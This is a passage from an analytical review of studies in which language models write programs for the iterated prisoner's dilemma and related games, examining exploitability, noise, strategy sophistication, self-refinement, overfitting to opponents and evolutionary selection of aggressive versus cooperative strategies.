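Llama's vector passes the test at both settings but earns only 0.57 points a round against a constant defector, barely more than Forgiver does. A strategy counts as a partner if exploiting it is unprofitable for the opponent, even if the strategy gives up most of its own points, as Llama's vector does.

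The percentage of successful random opponents is also a poor guide to exploitability because it doesn't show how much those opponents gain. When Pal and colleagues told the models the chance that a match would end after each round, the percentage for Claude's vector rose from 2% at a 1% chance to 22% at 10%, 50% at 20% and 100% at 50%. The best reply's gain rose only from 1.01 to 1.33 points per match, although the gain per round rose from 0.01 to 0.67 because the matches became much shorter.

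Changing the payoffs exposed a more serious weakness. When mutual cooperation earns each player 10 points and switching to defection gains a player $x$ more, a constant defector playing Forgiver alternates between $10+x$ and $x$ points. Its average is $5+x$, which is more than mutual cooperation earns whenever $x$ is above 5. Claude's vector was still Forgiver at $x = 9$, where a constant defector would average 14 points and Forgiver 4.5. This agrees with Pal and colleagues' classification for matches that never end, in which Claude's vector is a partner up to $x = 5$ and stops being a Nash strategy at 6.

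A longer memory can make a strategy more exploitable. When the prompt described two past rounds, Llama's strategy was no longer a Nash strategy, which Pal and colleagues attribute to excessive cooperation. The strategy usually forgives a single defection, as tit-for-two-tats does. Given its published probabilities, an opponent that alternates defection and cooperation would average about 3.7 points a round, and Llama's strategy would average 1.7. An opponent has nothing to gain by defecting against the same model's one-round strategy.

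### What aggressive programs earned from cooperative ones

The closest substitute for a best reply to the written programs is an aggressive program by the same model. The table gives the average points per round when each model's aggressive programs played its cooperative ones without noise, with the aggressive side's score first. The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Willis and colleagues, and the rest come from Zúñiga Bolívar.

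| Model | Default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.09, 1.55 | 2.29, 2.08 | 2.57, 2.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.42, 1.41 | 2.24, 2.02 | 2.18, 2.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.89, 1.89 | 1.92, 1.51 | 2.82, 2.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.24, 1.24 | 1.80, 0.99 | 2.29, 1.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.40, 2.40 | 1.97, 1.70 | 2.41, 2.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.08, 1.07 | 2.40, 2.39 | 1.43, 1.34 |
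| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.10, 1.65 | 2.16, 1.41 | 2.48, 1.87 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.09, 1.85 | 2.42, 2.19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.88, 1.88 | 2.29, 1.37 | 2.32, 2.17 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.84, 1.76 | 2.12, 1.17 | 2.02, 1.78 |

GPT-4o's aggressive programs outscored their opponents by about half a point a round in Default matches, but both sides would have earned 3 points a round by cooperating. The aggressive programs earned 0.91 points a round less than that, and their opponents earned 1.45 less. In all 30 combinations of model and prompt style, aggressive programs earned less against cooperative programs than cooperative programs earned against each other.

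This is good evidence that the models did not write aggressive programs that profit from cooperative ones on average, but it does not show that the cooperative programs are hard to exploit. Any opponent can earn 3 points a round from a program that never defects first by cooperating with it, so a best reply to such a program earns at least 3. The aggressive set's average of 2.09 therefore does not show how much more a better opponent could earn.

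Under Default, the two sides cooperated at nearly equal rates for six of the eight newer models, so their scores were nearly equal too. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cooperative programs were more lenient and finished about 450 points behind over 1,000 rounds. Cooperative programs could be harmed even when the scores were equal. Qwen3-Max's earned 1 point a round because both sides defected almost throughout.

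In the Prose condition, where the model first writes a strategy for a real-world scenario, several models' cooperative programs lost heavily to aggressive ones. GLM-5.1's cooperative programs averaged 1.168 points a round against 2.122 for the aggressive programs, and Kimi K2.5's averaged 1.374 against 2.291. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged 0.985, less than the 1 point a round that constant defection guarantees, while the aggressive programs averaged 1.796. The Gemini averages imply that the aggressive programs defected alone in 16% to 21% of rounds and that both sides defected in about three quarters.

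A user could easily miss this weakness because GLM's cooperative programs earned a perfect 3.000 against each other. Perhaps describing the game as a negotiation between firms or countries leads a model to write programs that give more second chances. But the pattern isn't universal. GPT-5.4 Mini's two sides differed by only 0.001 points a round under Prose, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative programs lost just as heavily under Refine.

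The averages also don't show how programs within each set differ. If five of 25 cooperative programs always cooperated and the other 20 retaliated promptly, constant defectors would average 1.8 points against the set, and the set would average 0.8. Those figures are close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's, yet most of the programs would be safe. Running each program separately against a few simple exploiters, such as constant defection and alternation, would show whether a set has a few very weak programs or many slightly weak ones.

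Against aggressive opponents, cooperative programs earned more than aggressive programs did in 21 of the 30 combinations. In GPT-4o's Default set, one of the nine exceptions, the cooperative programs earned 1.55 and the aggressive ones earned 1.81.

### The Index of Differential Capabilities

Zúñiga Bolívar summarises each set of payoffs in a single number, the Index of Differential Capabilities:

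$$\mathrm{ICD} = \frac{\bar u(A)}{\bar u(C)}, \qquad \bar u(k) = \frac{u(k,A) + u(k,C) + u(k,N)}{3}.$$

Here $A$, $C$ and $N$ stand for the aggressive, cooperative and neutral sets. The index compares how well aggressive and cooperative programs do against an equal mixture of all three attitudes. An index of 1 means they do equally well, and a lower index means the cooperative programs do better. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 under Default, aggressive programs average 1.585 and cooperative programs average 2.620, so the index is 0.605. Across the eight newer models and three prompt styles, the index ranges from 0.430 to 0.925.

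The index is a reasonable summary of which attitude scores better in a mixed field, but it does not measure exploitability. Only one of its six payoffs shows what aggressive programs earned against cooperative ones, and only one shows what the cooperative programs earned in those matches. The other four can easily outweigh these two.

Sets with similar indexes can differ in how far their cooperative programs fall behind their aggressive ones. In the Prose sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash has an index of 0.822 and GPT-5.4 Mini 0.825. Gemini's cooperative programs finished 0.81 points a round behind its aggressive ones, while GPT-5.4 Mini's two groups finished practically level. The indexes are still close because Gemini's programs earned less in nearly every pairing, including those between cooperative programs.

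A high index does not show that a model is good at aggression either, because the index can rise when aggressive programs cooperate more. It rose under Refine for all eight models, which Zúñiga Bolívar interprets as a narrowing of the gap between aggressive and cooperative capabilities. The highest values are 0.925 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.913 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when Claude's aggressive programs played its cooperative ones under Refine, they earned 2.82 points a round and the cooperative programs earned 2.77, which both sides could achieve only by cooperating most of the time. Willis and colleagues also explained GPT-4o's improvement under Refine by saying that its aggressive programs scored better because they cooperated more. A successful exploiter would raise the index too, so readers need the separate payoffs to tell the two causes apart.

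### Mistakes make forgiveness valuable

Without noise, tit-for-tat looks ideal because it cooperates fully with its copy and leaves nothing to exploit. With 10% noise it does much worse, because accidents start cycles of retaliation. Pal and colleagues point out that two tit-for-tat players can settle into mutual cooperation, mutual defection or alternation, and that errors move them between these patterns. In the long run each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, independently of the other, and the average is

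$$\frac{3 + 0 + 5 + 1}{4} = 2.25.$$

Lower noise does not change this long-run average, although the players take longer to reach it. The next table compares tit-for-tat with other strategies, using the payoffs and 10% noise. Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift respond to the moves as played, including accidental ones.

| Strategy | Two copies earn, with noise | Best reply earns, without noise |
|---|---|---|
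| Always cooperate | 2.89 | 5 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2.87 | 4 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one third of defections | 2.74 | 3 |
| Forgiver | 2.65 | 3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.60 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 3 |
| Grim trigger | 1.30 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1.29 | 1 |

More forgiving strategies recover better from accidents, but too much forgiveness rewards deliberate defection. If generous tit-for-tat forgives a fraction $q$ of defections, an opponent that alternates defection and cooperation averages $(5 + 3q)/2$ points per round. This exceeds the 3 points per round from mutual cooperation when $q$ is above one third.

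In the noisy tournaments of Willis and colleagues, GPT-4o's cooperative programs averaged 2.62 against each other under Default, about the same as two win-stay lose-shift players would score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averaged 2.07, less than two tit-for-tat players would score, so they probably include some harsher programs, such as grim trigger or programs with long punishments.

Willis and colleagues infer from Claude's average score of 2.07 that both sides defected in about half of all rounds, which is slightly too high. With 10% noise, exactly one player defects in at least 18% of rounds even when both intend the same move. Given that score, both sides could have defected in at most 42% of rounds.

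The Prose prompt raised the average for Claude's cooperative programs from 2.07 to 2.51. Willis and colleagues suggest that the model allows for accidents better when it reasons about a real situation. The added forgiveness also made the programs easier to exploit. Without noise, Claude's cooperative programs finished 0.22 points a round behind its aggressive ones under Prose, compared with 0.01 under Default. GPT-4o's Prose programs reached 2.74 with noise, equal to generous tit-for-tat, but finished 0.44 points a round behind aggressive opponents.

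Aggressive programs also lost fewer points for their aggression when there was noise. The table shows how many fewer points per round an aggressive program earned than a cooperative program did against the same cooperative opponents.

| Model and prompt style | Cost of aggression without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Default | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, Refine | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, Prose | 0.53 | 0.21 |
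| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise makes aggression harder to detect, because a program cannot distinguish a deliberate defection from an accidental one. This fits the results for GPT-4o's Default and Prose sets, where aggressive programs earned more from cooperative ones with noise than without it, but not for Claude's Refine set, where they earned less with noise (2.02 points instead of 2.18). With noise, the aggressive programs in the Refine set earned almost as much from cooperative programs as those programs earned with each other, but only because the cooperative programs' average with each other fell from 2.86 to 2.05.

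Zúñiga Bolívar also ran the newer models' programs with noise but reports only which attitudes survived selection, not the payoffs. The published results therefore do not show whether the newer models' cooperative programs recover from accidents better than GPT-4o's did.

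## How sophisticated the written strategies are

A program that punishes deliberate defection but recovers from accidents has to do more than copy the opponent's last move. Elaborate code is one kind of sophistication, and language models often write programs with score totals and pattern detectors. A strategy can also be sophisticated because it plays differently from any simple rule, scores better than simple rules do, or is new. A program can have any one of these four qualities without the others.

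### Long code that plays tit-for-tat

The first function below is tit-for-tat. The second adds up both players' points and defects only when it is behind.

```python
def tit_for_tat(mine, theirs):
    return theirs[-1] if theirs else "C"

def score_keeper(mine, theirs):
    points = {"CC": (3, 3), "CD": (0, 5), "DC": (5, 0), "DD": (1, 1)}
    my_total, their_total = 0, 0
    for m, t in zip(mine, theirs):
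        my_total += points[m + t][0]
        their_total += points[m + t][1]
    return "C" if my_total >= their_total else "D"
```

Without noise, the two functions play identically against every opponent. The gap between the players' total scores changes only when one player defects alone, and then by 5 points. The score keeper starts level with its opponent, so only four kinds of round can occur.

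| Lead before the round | Score keeper's move | Opponent's move | Lead after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 |
| 0 | Cooperate | Defect | −5 |
| −5 | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |
| −5 | Defect | Defect | −5 |

The score keeper is behind exactly when the opponent has just defected, which is when tit-for-tat would defect too.

The extra code starts to matter when there is noise. If noise turns one of the score keeper's moves into a defection, the score keeper goes 5 points ahead. The opponent's retaliation evens the totals, and the score keeper keeps cooperating, whereas tit-for-tat would retaliate in turn. Two score keepers therefore return to mutual cooperation after a single punishment. At 10% noise, they would average about 2.80 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two copies of tit-for-tat.

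A researcher could easily miss this difference, because the two functions respond identically to all 1,023 sequences of moves an opponent can make in up to nine rounds. To tell the functions apart, the researcher also has to change the program's own past moves, as noise would. This raises the number of histories to 349,525, which a computer can still check quickly.

### What the programs contain

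Willis and colleagues noticed pattern detectors and score comparisons when they read their 2025 programs, but they did not count how many programs had each feature or how often it changed a move.

A pattern detector can earn points against an opponent that ignores what the other player does. Tit-for-tat averages 2.5 points a round against an opponent that always alternates between cooperation and defection, while a program that detects the pattern and then always defects averages 3. The program gains by detecting that the opponent will not punish defection. Predicting the opponent's next move does not help by itself, because defection scores more in a single round whatever that move is.

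The same detector can also lower a program's score. Two players taking turns retaliating produce the same alternating pattern, although each is reacting to the other. If the program mistakes this for a fixed cycle and defects from then on, a tit-for-tat opponent will defect too, and the program will earn 1 point a round. It could have returned to earning 3 by forgiving one defection instead.

Comparing scores did not obviously help Claude 3.5 Sonnet either. Under noise, its cooperative programs earned less when playing each other than GPT-4o's did, and GPT-4o's did not compare scores. The exact rule could explain this. A program that cooperates when scores are level can cooperate with its copy, but two programs that cooperate only when ahead can't both cooperate at once.

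### A contest with human-written strategies

Willis and colleagues also tested the programs against strategies that people had written. They used the format of a 1996 tournament by Beaufils and colleagues, with 11 standard algorithms, including tit-for-tat and a program that moves at random. For each language model, they added an aggressive, a cooperative and a neutral player, each of which drew one of its 25 programs at random before every match. They ran the tournament 200 times.

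For both models, the cooperative and neutral players did well and the aggressive players did poorly. Willis and colleagues conclude that the models are better at writing cooperative strategies, but add that the aggressive ones might do better against other opponents. Most of the language models' players also had more variable scores than the human-written algorithms, partly because of the random draw and partly because the programs within a set differed considerably in quality.

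Doing well in this field does not require a sophisticated strategy. A plain copy of tit-for-tat could do well, and the cooperative and neutral programs mostly played something close to that. They also had each other as reliable partners.

Scores against the random program would reveal more, especially in matches with noise. Without noise, tit-for-tat averages 2.25 points a round against the random program, while constant defection averages 3. Grim trigger also scores close to 3 against the random program, which soon defects, and it earns 3 against tit-for-tat, which never defects first. With noise, grim trigger would soon stop cooperating with tit-for-tat too. To do well against both, a program would then have to forgive accidental defections and still recognise random play. Running each of the 25 programs separately would show how many manage this, whereas an average could hide one excellent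 program among many ordinary ones.

### Variety between programs

If a model wrote the same strategy every time, its 25 programs would be no more informative than one. The entropy measure that Zúñiga Bolívar used, which sorts programs into ten bands by cooperation rate, gave these results for the four Chinese models:

| Model | Default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
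| Qwen3-Max | 0.00 | 1.21 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.22 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.69 |

A set of programs spread evenly over $e^H$ bands has an entropy of $H$. Qwen's 0.00 therefore corresponds to a single band for each attitude, and GLM's 1.69 to about five and a half. Among these four models, GLM's rewritten programs also differed least between attitudes. Zúñiga Bolívar likewise found high variety and little difference between attitudes in Gemini 3.1 Pro's rewritten programs.

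The prompt mattered as much as the model. Qwen's programs showed no measurable variety under the Default prompt but scored 1.21 for variety under the Prose prompt, so Qwen can write more than one kind of strategy.

Equal cooperation rates also don't prove that the programs were identical. Either tit-for-tat or grim trigger could have produced Qwen's Default figures, but against an opponent that defects only in the first of 1,000 rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates 999 times and grim trigger cooperates once.

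High entropy can be equally misleading. A model could reach nearly the maximum entropy by writing the same coin-flipping program 25 times with different probabilities of cooperation, even though all 25 would ignore the opponent. Measuring variety in how programs respond requires comparing the moves they make after the same history of play, as Willis and colleagues later did for group games.

### Recall or invention

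A model that writes tit-for-tat has probably recalled it. The strategy appears in textbooks, popular science books and public code, and so do most of the refinements a model is likely to add. Even a well-designed program for the iterated prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence that the model worked out the design from the rules.

One way to look for recall is to remove the cues that might trigger it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then removed the comments and replaced the class names, and in a harder version replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

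The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time with the original code, 88.0% without comments and class names, and 84.2% with every name replaced, so it evidently did not depend on labels such as "TitForTat". Some other models depended on names more. When the models answered without reasoning step by step, replacing the names lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 81.7% to 72.2% and Qwen 2.5 Coder's from 68.5% to 49.8%.

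These results are good evidence that the stronger models can follow a strategy's logic. They do not rule out recall, because renaming variables leaves the structure of a familiar program intact. Predicting what a program will do is also easier than designing one.

### The Coin Game

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also compared programs for the prisoner's dilemma with programs for the Coin Game, which has no equally famous solution. A red and a blue player move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two points when the opponent takes a coin of that colour. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour and defect by taking every coin.

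Kimi K2 wrote the programs for both games. It first described a strategy in prose, then coded it, and the program played ten rounds. The model could then study the opponent's last program and the results before writing the next one. Each pairing of players had ten runs of ten such cycles. Unlike the programs in the other studies, these could also read the opposing program's code during play, which makes this a different game.

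Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured the code in two ways. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, so it rises with every condition or loop. Halstead effort uses a program's operators and the values they act on to estimate how hard the program is to understand. In the Coin Game, both measures rose over the cycles and dipped slightly at the end. In the prisoner's dilemma, both fell throughout as the programs settled on variants of tit-for-tat.

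Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner attribute the fall to simple reciprocity being nearly optimal and hard to exploit. A model returning to the best-known answer would produce the same trend. Part of the fall also has little to do with how the programs play, because the early ones contained code for reading the opponent's program and the later ones mostly dropped it. The rise in the Coin Game is better evidence that the model can build on its own work, though moving around a grid needs more code than choosing between two moves.

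To find out what the added code was for, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had GPT-4o mark five features as present or absent in each program after the first cycle. GPT-4o received the strategy's description and code, along with the opponent's previous description and code.

| Feature | What the judge looked for |
|---|---|
| Independent development | No reaction to the opponent's previous program |
| Exploitation attempt | Use of a weakness in that program |
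| Counter measure | Defence against something that program does |
| Direct imitation | Core logic copied from that program |
| Feint | A design mainly meant to mislead the opponent |

The judge found independent development in only 9.9% of cases. The other features depended on the goal in the prompt. Programs written to earn points without deceiving or exploiting anyone relied mostly on countermeasures and accounted for most of the imitation. Programs written under prompts that permitted deception had the most exploitation attempts and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. Programs written only to maximise points mixed attack and defence. The patterns were similar in both games.

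These labels partly reflect how the model described its strategy, because the judge could read the description. A model that has just been told to deceive may describe an ordinary move as a trick. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also give an example that is easier to verify, a deceptive program for the Coin Game that listed its possible moves, simulated a greedy opponent's reply to each, and chose the move with the best result. This is much more sophisticated than reacting to the last move, but looking one step ahead is a standard technique in game programming, so the model may have recalled the method and worked out only how to apply it.

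A small change to the prisoner's dilemma would make it easier to tell whether a model is reasoning or recalling a known strategy. If defecting on a cooperator earned 8 points instead of 5, two players who took turns defecting would average 4 points each per round, more than the 3 they would get from constant cooperation. A tit-for-tat program written from memory would cooperate throughout and earn 3. A better program would move at random until the two players made different moves, then copy the opponent's last move, which keeps the players alternating. This program is simple, but to write it, a model would have to notice that the usual advice no longer applies.

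### Self-criticism

People rarely get a strategy right on the first attempt, and entrants to Axelrod's second tournament could study the results of the first. Under Refine, a language model revises its strategy using only its own criticism.

Aggressive programs earned more after rewriting, but cooperative programs did slightly worse by one measure, the payoff they earned from each other. That payoff fell in nine of ten cases across Willis and colleagues' 2025 study and eight newer models, four from Zúñiga Bolívar's *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and four from *Not a Monolith*. The drop was 0.015 points a round or less for five models. It was larger for GPT-5.4 Mini (3.000 to 2.846), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.99 to 2.86), Gemini 3.1 Pro (2.998 to 2.685) and GLM-5.1 (3.000 to 2.693). The payoff rose by 0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

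Two programs that never defect first always earn 3 points each, so in the last two cases some of the rewritten programs must have begun to defect unprovoked. Asking a model to find faults may encourage this. Tit-for-tat never tests whether an opponent would retaliate against a defection, and a critic can easily list that as a missed opportunity. Fixing it means adding a test defection, which loses points whenever the opponent retaliates. A model could discover this loss from the results of a few matches, but it has to foresee the loss if it only rereads its strategy.

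### Writing programs to beat earlier ones

Several groups have given models the missing feedback by having new programs compete with older ones. *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (2025) does this for checkers, starting with three programs that a model wrote without information about any opponent. Every pair plays 1,000 games, and an algorithm uses the results to find an approximate Nash equilibrium. Here, a Nash equilibrium is a set of probabilities for choosing between the programs that an opponent cannot exploit by playing any of the same programs.

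The model then receives the code of all the programs in this mixture and writes several candidates to beat it. Each candidate plays 1,000 games against the mixture, and the best one joins the population. The experiment consisted of 20 runs of five rounds each and used CodeLlama 7B, a small and now old model.

The measure of progress was the total probability the equilibrium gave to the original three programs. After five rounds, these three made up 37.5% of the population, so they should have received about that share of the probability if the new programs were no better. They received less, which suggests that the later programs were stronger.

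But the procedure would have made progress even if the model had learned nothing from its opponents' code, because it wrote several candidates and kept the best. A control group of candidates written without seeing the code, then tested and selected in the same way, would show how much the model's analysis added. The measure also compares only programs from the same process, and a program can beat its predecessors without being good against other opponents.

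In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), Lv, Zhang and colleagues used a wrestling game in which the aim is to push the opponent's ball out of a ring without running out of energy. The model starts each iteration from the three highest-rated programs so far. In response to a second prompt, it analyses match records, lists the program's faults and suggests repairs. The model keeps revising the program until it wins more than 60% of its matches against a pool of earlier successful programs. The program then joins the pool.

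After 20 improvements, newer programs had higher ratings than older ones, and the final program won every match against four simple baselines. The rise in ratings partly reflects selection, because a program could enter the pool only by beating those already in it. The baselines were also weak. One moved at random, two came from single prompts, and the model had revised the fourth only after matches against the random player. Removing parts of the procedure gave more useful evidence. Programs did better when the model analysed the match records before rewriting the code, and when it kept a summary of lessons from earlier attempts.

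*Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators* is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Its models revise complete Python strategies after tournaments against a changing "hall of fame" of strong programs. With five models, the process produced cooperative strategies that outperformed standard reciprocal ones. It also produced deceptive strategies that disguised themselves, drew the opponent in, and then collected the payoff. These would be sophisticated in behaviour as well as code. How impressive the scores are depends on the opponents, because a strategy that betrays trust does well only where enough opponents are slow to punish.

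In checkers and wrestling, a program should try to win, and its opponent's loss is its own gain. That goal does not suit the prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat never wins a match, and a model told to maximise its win rate would do best to write a program that always defects, so feedback for this game has to be in points.

### Strategies that machines trained

Researchers had automated this kind of search before language models could write code. In 2017, Harper and colleagues fixed the form of a strategy and let an algorithm adjust its details. One form was a lookup table like the one that won the enlarged version of Axelrod's second tournament. That table assigns a move to each of the 64 possible combinations of six earlier moves. Other forms included small neural networks and machines with up to 16 internal states.

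The usual algorithm kept 40 versions at a time. In each of 500 generations, it scored them against the library's strategies, kept the best ten and replaced the other 30 with altered copies of those ten. One training run tried about 15,000 versions, far more than the five rounds of the checkers experiment or the 20 improvements in PolicyEvolve. But the algorithm made its changes at random, whereas a language model can read a record of a lost match and alter the part of the program that caused the loss.

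The trained strategies took the first 11 places in a tournament of 176. Some of the leading results were:

| Strategy | Origin | Median points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with 64 entries | Trained | 2.956 |
| Machine with 16 states | Trained | 2.953 |
| Best strategy using only the previous round | Trained | 2.901 |
| DBS | Designed by people | 2.857 |
| Omega TFT | Designed by people | 2.841 |

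Harper and colleagues conclude that complex strategies are hard for people to design but can be very effective, contrary to the folklore that simple ones are best. The results support this, but the advantage is small. The 64-entry table earned 0.055 points a round more than a trained strategy that remembered one round. The one-round strategy always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and cooperated 52% of the time after only its opponent had defected. After defecting alone, it always defected again, so it took advantage of opponents that did not retaliate.

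None of the leading trained strategies defected first. The search produced this behavior without any instruction to cooperate, because never defecting first scored well against these opponents. A language model may write a similar cooperative program by copying the idea from a book. Willis and colleagues' contest included no trained strategies, so it does not show how the language models' programs would do against them.

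### Better strategies or a better fit

Feedback can raise a program's score by making it play better in general or by adapting it to the opponents that supplied the feedback. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to score the original program $\sigma$ and the revised program $\sigma'$ against the opponents $F$ used for feedback and against a separate group $G$:

$$\Delta_F = u(\sigma', F) - u(\sigma, F), \qquad \Delta_G = u(\sigma', G) - u(\sigma, G).$$

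Here $u(\sigma, F)$ is the average points per round that $\sigma$ earns against the opponents in $F$. If both differences are large, the revision improved the program's play in general, but if only $\Delta_F$ is large, it fitted the program to the opponents in $F$.

The clearest test with language models used another game, a maritime version of capture the flag between teams of three. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a model improve programs for this game. The model started from four handwritten programs and rewrote complete files of 500 to 1,700 lines for 400 iterations. Their system, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the opponents that later programs face, gives more weight to the hardest opponent, and confirms promising results with 20 games per opponent instead of three. They compared it with two existing systems that do none of this. The table gives average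 win rates over three runs against five opponents used during development and five held back.

| System | Model | Familiar opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% |
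| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve's programs did slightly better than FAMOU's against familiar opponents and far worse against new ones. A researcher who tested only familiar opponents would have chosen the wrong system. Some of the drop in each row may be because the new opponents were harder, but all the systems faced the same opponents, so the gap between FAMOU and the others needs another explanation.

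Li and colleagues credit the changing pool of opponents for FAMOU's results, but their own tests suggest that careful measurement mattered at least as much. Removing the 20-game checks lowered FAMOU's combined score of win rate and winning margin by 0.136, compared with 0.071 when they stopped adding champions to the pool. Scores from three games had almost no correlation with scores from 20 to 40 games (0.11), so a system relying on three games often selected lucky programs. Each of these tests was run only once, which is not enough to rank the causes with confidence. FAMOU also used more computation than its rivals for the same number of iterations.

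A program from FAMOU then came first in the hardware round robin of a 2026 competition and third in simulation. This is better evidence of general improvement than any test against opponents the researchers chose. Li and colleagues also point to tactics the starting programs lacked, such as simulating 23 possible headings before choosing one. They note that this adapts a 1997 robot navigation method, so the model brought in a known idea.

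Harper and colleagues' results show the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma. The lookup table that won without noise finished outside the top 15 when 5% of moves were changed at random. DBS, designed to distinguish accidental moves from intentional ones, won the noisy tournament with 2.573 points a round. A neural network trained with noise came second with 2.534 and still came 11th without noise. Training with noise lowered its score somewhat in the noiseless tournament but made it much more dependable. The trained strategies were not completely fitted to their training opponents, since most had trained on an older version of the library that lacked DBS and several other strategies.

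No strategy is best against every opponent, so a user who knows the likely opponents should want a program adapted to them. This adaptation becomes a problem when the opponents change, or when researchers present a high score as evidence of general skill.

The Axelrod-Python library would make it easy to test language models properly. A model could revise its program using results against half of the strategies and then play the other half, with and without noise. The researcher would have to put similar strategies in the same half, because the library contains many variants of tit-for-tat, and a program tuned to one is in effect tuned to the others. A third group could consist of programs written by other language models, which the library's developers could not have anticipated and which would be the most relevant opponents for a program meant to play against such programs.

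## What happens when successful strategies are copied

People who have a language model write their strategies can see whose programs earn the most and ask for the same kind. As more of them do this, the mix of programs changes, and because a program's score depends on its opponents, the most profitable kind can change too. A single tournament doesn't show where this leads, so the studies of model-written strategies simulate the process.

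### The Moran process

Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a model of selection that comes from population genetics and dates from 1958. Their simulations have twelve players, each with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and repeat three steps:

1. Every player plays a 1,000-round match against each of the other eleven. Before each match, both players draw one of the 25 programs for their attitude at random.
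2. The simulation picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to the points it earned in its eleven matches.
3. The copy replaces a player picked at random, with the same chance for everyone.

A run ends when all twelve players have the same attitude. This always happens eventually, because an attitude that dies out cannot return. In one run that started with eight aggressive players, all twelve were aggressive after 29 repetitions.

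A copy of a successful strategy keeps its attitude but not its specific program. An excellent program in a mediocre set of 25 therefore cannot spread on its own, and the programs never improve. Willis and colleagues intended this, because they were studying the typical result of a prompt rather than the best program in each set. The process resembles users copying each other's prompts and getting a new program each time.

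If everyone scored the same, each of the twelve original players would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population. An attitude's probability of taking over would equal its starting share. With four players of each attitude, that is 33% for each. With eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, it is 67%, 17% and 17%. An attitude that takes over more often than this has an advantage.

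### From payoffs to takeovers

The average payoffs between attitudes are enough to predict most of the results. With four players of each attitude, an aggressive player meets three other aggressive players, four cooperative ones and four neutral ones. For GPT-4o's programs under the Default prompt, its points per round, added up over the eleven matches, are

$$3 \times 1.81 + 4 \times 2.09 + 4 \times 2.26 = 22.83.$$

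A cooperative player gets 27.16 and a neutral one 27.13. The next player copied therefore has a 30% chance of being aggressive, while the next player replaced has a 33% chance. The difference is small, but it recurs at every step, and aggression took over in only 14 of 100 runs.

With eight aggressive players, the three scores are 21.37, 21.38 and 21.37. These are too close for selection to favor any of the three, and aggression took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share. Willis and colleagues conclude that aggressive players have neither an advantage nor a disadvantage when the others make up a third of the population.

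That is true of the starting mix, but the mix changes after the first replacement. With nine aggressive players, aggression pays better than the alternatives, and with seven it pays worse. The chance of a takeover depends on the whole range of mixes. Suppose that cooperative and neutral players count as one type, which is reasonable because they earn nearly the same. Let $r_j$ be the score of a non-aggressive player divided by that of an aggressive one when $j$ of the twelve are aggressive. Starting from $i$ aggressive players, aggression takes over with probability

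$$\frac{1 + r_1 + r_1r_2 + \dots + r_1r_2\cdots r_{i-1}}{1 + r_1 + r_1r_2 + \dots + r_1r_2\cdots r_{11}}.$$

If every $r_j$ is 1, the formula gives $i/12$, the starting share. The table compares the formula with the simulations for three sets of Default programs. The Qwen figures come from Zúñiga Bolívar's August study and rest on the assumption that neutral players earn as much as cooperative ones, since the two had identical cooperation rates.

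| Model | Aggressive players at the start | Scores (aggressive, cooperative, neutral) | Calculated takeovers | Simulated takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 22.83, 27.16, 27.13 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 21.37, 21.38, 21.37 | 61% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 16.12, 26.53, 26.74 | 5% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 16.64, 20.23, 20.70 | 36% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 4 | 11.03, 25.00, ≈ 25.00 | 1% | 1% |
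| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 11.02, 16.99, ≈ 16.99 | 20% | 19% |

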